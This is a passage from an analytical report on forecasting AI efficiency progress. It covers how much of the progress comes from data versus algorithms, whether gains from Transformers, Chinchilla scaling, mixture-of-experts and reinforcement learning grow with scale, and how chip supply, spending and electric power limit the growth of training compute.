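They also warn against concluding that model research mattered less, because they think its main contribution was to make large runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research went into overcoming these problems. An efficiency figure measured at 10^19 FLOP doesn't capture this contribution, because the 2019 recipe still works at that scale. At 10^25 FLOP the recipe might fail altogether, and no compute multiplier would describe the difference. If the largest runs stopped growing,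 however, developers would have less use for innovations that only make larger runs possible.

### Data gains depend on the measure of capability

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had already argued that forecasters should count data as a third factor alongside compute and algorithms. He based this on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements. His main example is that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, although he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. He credits almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks in benchmarks. The comparison does not isolate data quality, since training on a larger dataset also takes more compute. Millidge therefore proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute, and he expected the data to matter more than the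 recipes. Patel and Han's experiment is close to that proposal, and its result supports his expectation for small models.

Millidge uses "high-quality" to describe data that match the tasks developers care about. A recent model has been trained on vast numbers of synthetic mathematics, coding and multiple-choice problems, while Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, some of the data gain is a change in what models are good at. Forecasters should not apply that part of the multiplier to tasks that the new data do not cover.

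Data plays a much smaller role when progress is measured by loss. The innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* account for a gain of about 6,930 times, compared with the previous section's estimate of 22,000 times for pretraining. That leaves a factor of only 3.2 for data selection, better tokenizers and every smaller innovation. But loss on ordinary text barely reflects the benefit of training data that resemble exam questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data. Both views can be right, so a forecaster should use the same kind of measure, either test scores or loss, for both the data share and the total rate of progress.

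### Why filtering helps less in large runs

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing what they learn from good text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. Three simple filters, such as one that keeps only English, left between 28% and 50% of the text. Two full pipelines, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, left 13% and 2.1%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, with many passes over the text, and compared the lowest loss achieved by training on each.

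With a model of 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave worse results than four of the five filtered versions throughout training. From 330 million parameters upward, it gave better results than all five after enough training, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, most of the enlarged collections gave the 330-million-parameter model a lower loss after about 11 billion tokens of training. The model could presumably still learn which words tend to occur together.

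These results weaken the case for small-scale experiments, because a filter that helps a small model can harm a large one. They do not mean that frontier developers should stop filtering now, because unfiltered text took longer to overtake filtered text when the pool was larger. A model with a billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on RefinedWeb after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that using no filter would be best at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they cite for the largest current pretraining runs. This estimate is very rough, because the pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested. Still, a cap on compute near today's level would probably keep developers in the range where filtering helps.

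How strictly developers should filter data depends on their compute budget. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) explained in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best text is scarce and loses value quickly when a model is trained on it repeatedly. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP and follows the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the run needs about 41 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so the model would have to be trained on each of them about 11 times. Returns start to diminish after about four passes. To stay within four, the developer would need a filter that keeps at least 10 trillion tokens, which would lower their average quality. This conflict between quality and repetition would get worse every year if training compute kept growing, but would stop getting worse under a cap.

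Better filters can also still find better text in the same pool. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that a new filter improved Gemma 3 models on eight tests, compared with random selection from the same web datasets. The models were trained on 172 billion tokens, which is well below frontier scale. The new filter also did better than the one used to build FineWeb-Edu, an established dataset, but that comparison is inconclusive because the two methods used different language models to judge the text.

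### Using compute to make data

Developers who run short of good text can use compute to produce more. The simplest way is to have a language model rewrite web pages in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They found that, at larger data budgets, training on a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds natural text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural text.

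That speed-up leaves out the compute used to produce the rewrites. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it:

total compute = 6·N·D + 4·M·R·D

N is the number of parameters in the new model, D the number of training tokens, M the number of parameters in the rewriting model, and R the share of training tokens that are rewrites. The first term is the compute used for ordinary training, and the second is the compute used to read the original pages and write the new versions. If the rewriting model has 1.7 billion parameters and 32% of the training tokens are rewrites, rewriting adds 36% to the compute needed to train a model with 1 billion parameters, but less than 2% for one with 22 billion.

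The best share of rewrites therefore rises with the budget. Roberts and colleagues estimated that it grows from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP. At the larger budget, the model with 32% rewrites reached an error of 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 without rewrites. It also beat the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, although the rewriter was trained with about ten times as much compute. The compute figures for the new model exclude the rewriter's training, which is reasonable only if the rewriter already exists. Some of the gain also comes from what the rewriter had learned from specialised collections of code and mathematics. On those subjects, the new model did best when trained only on rewrites.

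A second experiment removed most of this advantage. The researchers used only 5 billion tokens of natural text. They trained a rewriter of the same size as the final model on that text alone, then briefly trained it on 7 million tokens of rewrites from a stronger model. When a model with 3 billion parameters was trained only on repeated passes over the natural text, its error began to rise after three passes. The best mixture of natural text and rewrites gave a lower error at every budget. Extra compute can therefore get more out of a fixed amount of text, though the gains were smaller with a different, stronger collection.

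There is a limit to how much more. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, express the value of repeated or paraphrased tokens in terms of fresh ones:

effective data = fresh tokens + η × derived tokens

The factor η lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the developer adds more derived tokens, so the amount of effective data approaches a ceiling. Under the formula Qin and colleagues fitted, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repetition can add effective data equal to at most about 4 times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only about 0.6 times for one with 70 billion. The figure for 70 billion is a long extrapolation, since they trained no model above 600 million parameters.

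They also project that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues object that rewrites helped their 22-billion-parameter model. But that model had plenty of natural text, and its rewriter had learned from other sources. Their experiment with a fixed stock of text went only up to 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what happens to large models when the text runs out.

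Generating text may take a substantial part of the compute budget in this situation. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), it took 26.7% of total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Distillation, introduced in the previous section, is another way to turn compute into better training material. The smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the single token in the text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied when this saves compute, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In simplified form, their cost formula is:

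total compute = 6·S·D + 2·T·D + 6·T·E

S and T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D and E are the numbers of tokens used to train the student and the teacher. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. For a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the first term is 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A teacher with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens raises the total to 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 13 times the compute needed to train the student alone.

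Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation always does worse than ordinary training on the same total budget if that budget must also cover training a teacher for only one student. Distillation does better when the teacher already exists or serves many students, until compute reaches the level where ordinary training catches up. That level is higher for larger students. A stronger teacher does not always help, because the student may be unable to imitate it.

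Distillation therefore contributes mainly to the catch-up progress and falling prices described in the previous section. If the largest training runs stopped growing, better teacher models would have to come from better methods or data, and catch-up gains would eventually slow as well.

### Treating the data share under a compute cap

Data gains would probably continue for some years under a cap. Filtering still helps at today's budgets, tests on small models need little compute, and laboratories already have models that can rewrite text. Developers can also buy new data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories. This data includes expert answers and practice environments, such as copies of websites where models learn to carry out tasks. Its supply depends more on money and expertise than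 on chips. Automated researchers might also speed up the search for better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages would slow rapid automated progress but not stop it.

Gains from data may end early. Patel and Han's 12-fold improvement came mostly from choosing better parts of one web archive, which they describe as using up a finite stock. OpenWebText was a crude selection that was easy to improve on, and each better filter leaves less to gain. Rewriting and repeating data extend the stock, but the benefit levels off at any fixed model size. Millidge expects progress to shift toward algorithms as the easy improvements in data run out.

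A forecaster can include both cases by splitting the yearly gain before projecting it. If s is the data share in orders of magnitude, a total gain of G per year consists of a data gain of G^s and a model gain of G^(1−s). With G = 3 and s = 2/3, these are 2.1-fold and 1.4-fold a year. If the model gain continues unchanged, five years under a cap give very different totals:

| Assumption about data gains | Total gain after five years |
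| --- | --- |
| They continue at the same rate | 243-fold |
| Each year's gain, in orders of magnitude, is half the previous year's | 26-fold |
| They stop at once | 6-fold |

For pretraining, the middle row is a reasonable default, because filtering and rewriting data should still help but the stock of data is limited. The rate of decline is an assumption, since no one has measured data progress under a compute cap. The share of two thirds comes from pretraining runs of at most 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error. A forecast that includes post-training therefore needs a separate estimate of how long new tasks and environments will keep improving models.

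## Testing whether an efficiency gain grows with scale

The split between data and models in the previous section comes from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, while the largest pretraining runs use about 50 million times as much compute. Applying the split to those runs assumes that neither gain changes with scale. Regressions on historical models, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, rely on a similar assumption. If some methods instead save a larger share of compute in larger runs, part of the measured progress would end when training runs stopped growing.

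Researchers can test whether an efficiency gain grows with scale by training models with an old and a new method at several scales and checking whether the gap between the methods widens.

### The gain as a function of compute

Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain at compute C, so that the new method with C/f(C) reaches the same error as the old method with C. Suppose that, above the floor, the old method's error is a·C^(−α) and the new method's is b·C^(−β). The two errors match when

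a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f(C))^(−β)

Solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. For example, if both exponents are 0.10 and the new method's error is always 20% lower, a/b is 1.25 and the gain is 1.25^10, or 9.3-fold. The gain grows with compute if β exceeds α. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss, as seems to happen with strict data filtering.

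The next table shows a gain that grows with scale, using α = 0.08, β = 0.10 and a = b = 1. Compute is given in multiples of a small starting run.

| Old method's compute | New method's compute | Error above the floor (both) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10^5 | 10^4 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 10^10 | 10^8 | 0.16 | 100 |

A laboratory that tried the new method only in the smallest run would find no benefit and might drop it.

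It is easy to put the wrong compute into the formula. The C in f(C) belongs to the old method, but a forecaster usually knows how much compute a developer used with the new one. In the table, a run of 10^8 with the new method has a gain of 100. Entering 10^8 as C gives only 40. If K is the new method's compute, the correct formula is

gain = (a/b)^(1/α)·K^(β/α−1)

### Small gains in small models

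*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies this approach to the 22,000-fold pretraining gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. The researchers began with ablations, in which they removed one improvement from a modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

Most of the improvements were small. One of the larger ones came from moving normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, from after each block of the network to before it. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Switching from the older stochastic gradient descent to AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

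Together, the changes reduced the required compute 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains the researchers had measured separately would have given 21.7-fold. Two improvements can fix the same weakness, and then the second adds little to a model that already has the first. Forecasters who multiply gains reported in separate papers will therefore probably overestimate the total.

The researchers also looked for estimates of improvements they had not tested, such as better tokenizers, and judged that these contribute less than another factor of 10. The known improvements therefore make small models less than 100 times more efficient, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

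### From LSTMs to Transformers

The largest change in this period was the switch to the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage in parallel and can use information from any earlier token directly.

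The researchers trained both architectures at eight widths on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11.2 million. For each architecture, they searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes and used the trend to set the rate for the other sizes. They then subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

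The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew as the target error fell. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute used by leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

Other estimates of the gain from the same switch vary widely. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. Ho and colleagues' paper of March 2024 gives about 7-fold, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 60-fold figure from the same study. If the gain depends on scale, studies at different scales would get different answers, which could explain some of this disagreement.

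By contrast, the gains from improvements made to Transformers after 2017 look scale-invariant, at least over the range tested. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four of these improvements: the activation function, the type and position of the normalization step, the way the model represents word order, and the learning-rate schedule. The modern version was more efficient, but the two scaling curves had almost the same exponent. Transformers trained with the older optimizer also improved with compute at about the same rate as those trained with AdamW.

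### Balancing parameters and data

A gain can also grow with scale when the model's design stays the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute (C) to enlarge the model, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the amount of training data as only C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Their correction is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

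Both rules can be put into the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which has one error term for parameters and another for data:

- Under Kaplan's rule, the parameter term falls as C^(−0.248) and the data term as C^(−0.076).
- Under the Chinchilla rule, both terms fall as roughly C^(−0.15).

Large models that follow Kaplan's rule run short of data, and the slowly falling data term comes to dominate their error. The architecture, the text and the exponents for parameters and data are the same in both cases. Only the division of the budget differs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives the gain from the correction:

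f(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20)·C·(28,738·C^(−0.2482) + 20.34·C^(−0.0756))^6.512

| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
| --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 2.6-fold |
| 10^19 | 1.0-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 | 18-fold |

Around 10^19 FLOP, the two rules recommend nearly the same model, so an experiment at that scale would show almost no gain. Experiments around 10^16 FLOP would suggest that the gain shrinks with compute. At very large budgets, the gain approaches a power law, C^0.51, and someone who tested only those budgets could mistake it for a difference in exponents between two architectures.

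This gain also cannot recur. Once developers balance their models correctly, repeating the correction saves nothing at any scale.

### The reconstructed total for 2023

The researchers combined these results to estimate the total gain over an LSTM by 2023. They assumed that a leading model used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, based on the trend for notable models, although the largest training run that year used about 10^25 FLOP. In the current version of the paper, from November 2026, their estimate is a 3,360-fold gain.

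| Source of the gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 | 0.41 |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The researchers' test Transformers already balanced parameters and data well, so the extrapolated gain over the LSTM included the benefit of the correction, which they divided out to get the factor of 352. An error in the Chinchilla formula would therefore raise one factor and lower the other without changing the total. For the factor of 352, the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the Transformer's compute, so checking that factor requires the formula with K. For the factor of 3.7, it is the compute under Kaplan's rule, which is C in the Chinchilla formula above.

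The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from November 2025, gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, and the abstract on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference still gives that figure. The revision reduced the LSTM-to-Transformer gain from 725-fold to 352-fold, which accounts for the whole difference between the totals. The measured gains in small models rose a little, from 6.3- to 7.9-fold and from 26- to 29-fold, but the extrapolated gain fell because the new curves diverge more slowly.

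The revision also raises the unexplained factor to 6.5, from 3.2 in the previous section. The total now averages 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, somewhat below the 2.7-fold a year from the regression on language models.

### The choice of reference algorithm

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method a forecaster compares against. Suppose developers train the same kind of modern Transformer every year, changing only the compute, which grows 4.2-fold annually. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over a plain Transformer does not grow.

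The 63% follows from the formula for the new method's compute. A gain proportional to K^0.34 rises by a factor of 4.2^0.34, or 1.63, when K rises 4.2-fold. In this example, the gain over LSTMs grows without any new invention, only because LSTMs would use the additional compute so inefficiently.

An efficiency gain measured against an old method can therefore grow quickly even when current methods have stopped improving. If a forecast of effective compute uses an LSTM as the reference, part of the gain grows only because physical compute does. A forecaster who treats that part as an independent trend will wrongly expect it to continue when physical compute stops growing.

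The current method is usually the best baseline for a forecast. The forecaster then estimates how much less compute next year's method will need to get the same result at the scale of the runs in question. This takes more work, because most published rates use older methods as the baseline and mix models of many sizes.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than tripled within the range of the experiments, so the measurements support the finding that it grows with scale. The size of the advantage at the frontier is much less certain, because the test runs used about 10^18 FLOP or less and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by at least four orders of magnitude.

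Over that distance, small errors in an exponent greatly change the estimated gain. In the earlier example, where the old method's exponent is 0.08 and the new method's is 0.10, the gain rises 10-fold when the new method's compute rises by four orders of magnitude. It would rise only 5-fold if the old method's exponent were 0.085, and 22-fold if it were 0.075. The paper's revision halved the main estimate, although the measurements at small scale barely changed.

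The LSTMs are the weakest part of the comparison. Researchers worked for years to find good settings for large Transformers, but few studied how to scale LSTMs after 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* keeps the LSTM at one layer and widens it. Earlier work recommends this for small models, but it may be a poor choice for large ones. Just turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM substantially, from 6.5 to 5.9.

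Better settings could raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. They narrowed a similar gap between optimizers. Researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent far worse than Adam for Transformers, but a 2025 study found only a small difference with the right settings. On the other hand, all the models processed only 128 tokens of text at a time. If Transformers gain most from long passages, their advantage is larger than the experiments show.

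The choice of floor is another source of error. Published estimates for similar web text range from 1.68 to 2.01, and the value used changes the slope of every fitted curve. Both architectures were trained on the same text and should have the same floor, so part of the error cancels in the comparison.

The study also covers only pretraining loss, not post-training, and takes its allowance for data from other papers. Its estimate that 88% of progress depended on scale therefore does not apply to the whole 3- to 10-fold yearly fall in required compute described in the section on measurement. For pretraining up to 2023, the evidence supports the conclusion that a large share of progress depended on scale, but the estimate of total progress could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

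### Mixture-of-experts models

The paper classifies the mixture of experts, a later change to the Transformer, as a scale-invariant gain of at most twofold. An ordinary, or "dense", Transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without performing many more operations per token.

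In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the gain directly by training more than 300 models. They compared the compute that dense and mixture-of-experts designs needed to reach the same loss, at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They tuned the learning rate and batch size to each budget.

The gain increased when a smaller share of the experts was active for each token, and also when total compute increased. For a design with 3.1% of its experts active, the team predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP. Its fitted formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain of this design by about 26%, from about 4.6-fold at 10^20 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^22. (This reads the logarithm of compute in the formula as base 10, which reproduces the published figure.)

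The team then tested the prediction at a larger scale. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, but the mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

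This test is stronger evidence than a fitted curve alone, because the models were much larger than those in the main comparison. But it confirms the size of the gain at only one scale, not its growth. The test also held the amount of data fixed, so a dense model with a different balance of parameters and data might have reached the same loss with less compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) report a larger estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They varied the size of the experts as well as the size of the model and the amount of data. According to their fitted law, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and the gain exceeds 40-fold above 10^25 FLOP. The gain therefore doubles over five orders of magnitude, growing about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute.

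The 40-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 3.7 billion parameters, only a small fraction of them active. The fitted curves are also very flat. Combining the exponents for parameters and data gives about 0.063 for dense models, so a 1% difference in the loss above the floor corresponds to a 17% difference in compute. Small errors in the losses can therefore cause large errors in the estimated gain.

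Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons why their estimate is lower. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, whereas Tian's team adjusted them to each budget. Krajewski's team also activated a smaller share of each model's experts, which should make the gain larger. The two studies also define expert size differently.

In a third study, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller benefit. They used standard-sized experts and sent each token to just one. They give the example of a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, a 1.7-fold gain. The saving still increased with both the compute budget and the number of experts.

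| Study | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at larger scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1.7-fold (example) | rises |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.6-fold (from their formula) | over 7-fold at 10^22 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20-fold | over 40-fold beyond 10^25 |

All three contradict an earlier result by Clark and colleagues, who concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones disappears beyond a certain size. Clark's team trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need more data than dense ones to reach their best performance, so the larger ones were probably undertrained. When later researchers increased the training data along with the compute budget, the advantage grew too.

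Theory gives some reason to doubt that the gain keeps growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense models when model size is measured in active parameters, and identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants. By the formula for f(C), changing only the constants gives a fixed gain. The measured growth is slow enough that the gain could be gradually approaching such a fixed value, and experiments over two or three orders of magnitude can hardly rule that out.

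Hardware may also limit the gain in ways that a count of operations does not measure. The router leaves most experts idle for any one token, but the chips must still hold all of them in memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single Nvidia H100. With a training budget of 10^21 FLOP, the best number was 32 or more. At 10^23 it was 8, and at 10^24 the best choice was a dense model. A company that can spread a model across many chips avoids this limit, but it needs fast connections between them.

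If the gain grows with scale, the earlier comparison with plain Transformers needs correcting. If it grows by 26% for each tenfold increase in compute, models whose compute rises 4.2-fold a year would see their efficiency advantage over dense Transformers grow by about 16% a year, instead of staying constant. That is still far below the 63% a year measured against LSTMs.

These results should not simply replace the 2-fold allowance in the total for 2023. That allowance is based on older comparisons and leaves out the newer designs because they came after the period studied. For progress since 2024, however, a fixed 2-fold gain is probably too low.

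### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with much of the recent progress, may also help more at larger scale. Developers train reasoning models this way by giving them problems whose answers a program can check, then strengthening whatever behavior led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that the shift to reasoning models gave about the same benefit as 10 times more pretraining compute, not counting the extra compute needed to run them. That estimate is for one point in time, and no one has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute.

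There are reasons to expect the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning to grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. If a weak model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. For a stronger model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, the chance is 63%. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving under reinforcement learning at a much lower level of performance than larger ones. Forethought considers a scale-dependent gain likely but calls the evidence inconclusive.

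It would be hard to design a clean test of whether reinforcement learning's efficiency gains grow with scale. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and several rounds of data selection, so researchers would have to hold many more choices constant than when comparing two architectures. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how much this training helps models with tasks unlike those they were trained on, which is probably where much of its value lies.

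Until someone runs such a test, a forecaster can calculate the result for more than one exponent. If reinforcement learning gives a 10-fold gain in a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP, a scale-invariant gain would also be 10-fold at 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. If the gain instead grew with pretraining compute to the power of 0.1, about the rate implied by the mixture-of-experts formula of Tian and colleagues, it would be 6-fold at 10^23 FLOP and 16-fold at 10^27.

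## Estimating how far physical compute can still grow

An efficiency gain that grows with scale, like the one from mixture-of-experts models, keeps growing only while training runs get larger. A forecaster therefore has to project physical compute before estimating the efficiency multiplier. Over the next five to ten years, money, electricity, chip factories and construction time will determine how much compute grows. Over several decades, the physical limits on energy efficiency matter too.

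### Training runs grow faster than the supply of chips

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold.

The supply of chips grows more slowly. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. In this unit, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

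The total stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so the largest run takes up a share of the world's chips that grows about 1.9-fold a year (5 ÷ 2.6). A rough calculation gives an idea of how long that can last:

1. In April 2025, AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents. At 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second (16-bit) and 40% utilization, those chips perform about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year.
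2. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.4% of that.
3. Suppose one company comes to control 30% of the world's chips and puts 40% of their yearly output into a single run. The run then takes 12% of the world's capacity, which is 30 times the share of Grok 4.
4. At 1.9-fold a year, a 30-fold rise takes about five years, until 2030.

The percentages in the third step are assumptions. With half of each, the room lasts only about three years.

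Longer training runs also contributed to past growth in compute, but that contribution will end soon. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that are probably not worthwhile. If training time stops growing and nothing else changes, compute growth will fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year.

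The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the industry for a few more years by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry.

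### Why rising budgets cannot sustain 4- or 5-fold growth

The compute that developers buy depends on how much they spend and how much each dollar buys:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and the cost of frontier training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the observed growth in training compute. The same calculation also fits the industry as a whole. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) by about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is 2.5, the same as the growth in chip sales.

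Epoch AI estimates that total capital expenditure on AI will approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. For the industry's yearly chip purchases to grow 4-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49), and for 5-fold growth, 3.4-fold. The table starts from spending of $1 trillion in 2027.

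| Year | Spending for 4-fold growth | Spending for 5-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $11 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $38 trillion |
| 2031 | $52 trillion | $127 trillion |

By 2031, 5-fold growth would cost more than the world's current annual output. The world could pay for it only if the whole economy grew dramatically faster. The table's assumption that hardware performance per dollar will keep rising by 49% a year is also fairly optimistic, since longer-run estimates are nearer 30% to 40%.

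Flat spending would slow the growth of the chip stock without stopping it. Suppose buyers added 2 units last year, tripling the stock from 1 unit to 3. If they spend the same amount every year and each dollar buys 49% more than the year before, they add 3.0 units, then 4.4, then 6.6. The stock grows 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and the rate approaches 1.49-fold. If chips also stop improving, the stock grows 1.7-fold, 1.4-fold and 1.3-fold, and the rate keeps falling. Both calculations ignore chips that wear out. A forecaster who assumes the stock stops growing as soon as budgets stop rising will therefore underestimate compute for several years.

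### Electric power

AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario. Chip sales imply a similar figure. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because servers, networks and cooling also need power, so running all these chips would take about 28 gigawatts.

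The world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average, and AI uses at most about 1% of that. Delivering enough power to one place is harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. In a separate count by Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year.

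*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past growth continues, the leading system in 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. The largest sites now approach 1 gigawatt. If the power demand of the largest site keeps doubling every 10 months, it will reach 9 gigawatts in about 32 months, or around the middle of 2029.

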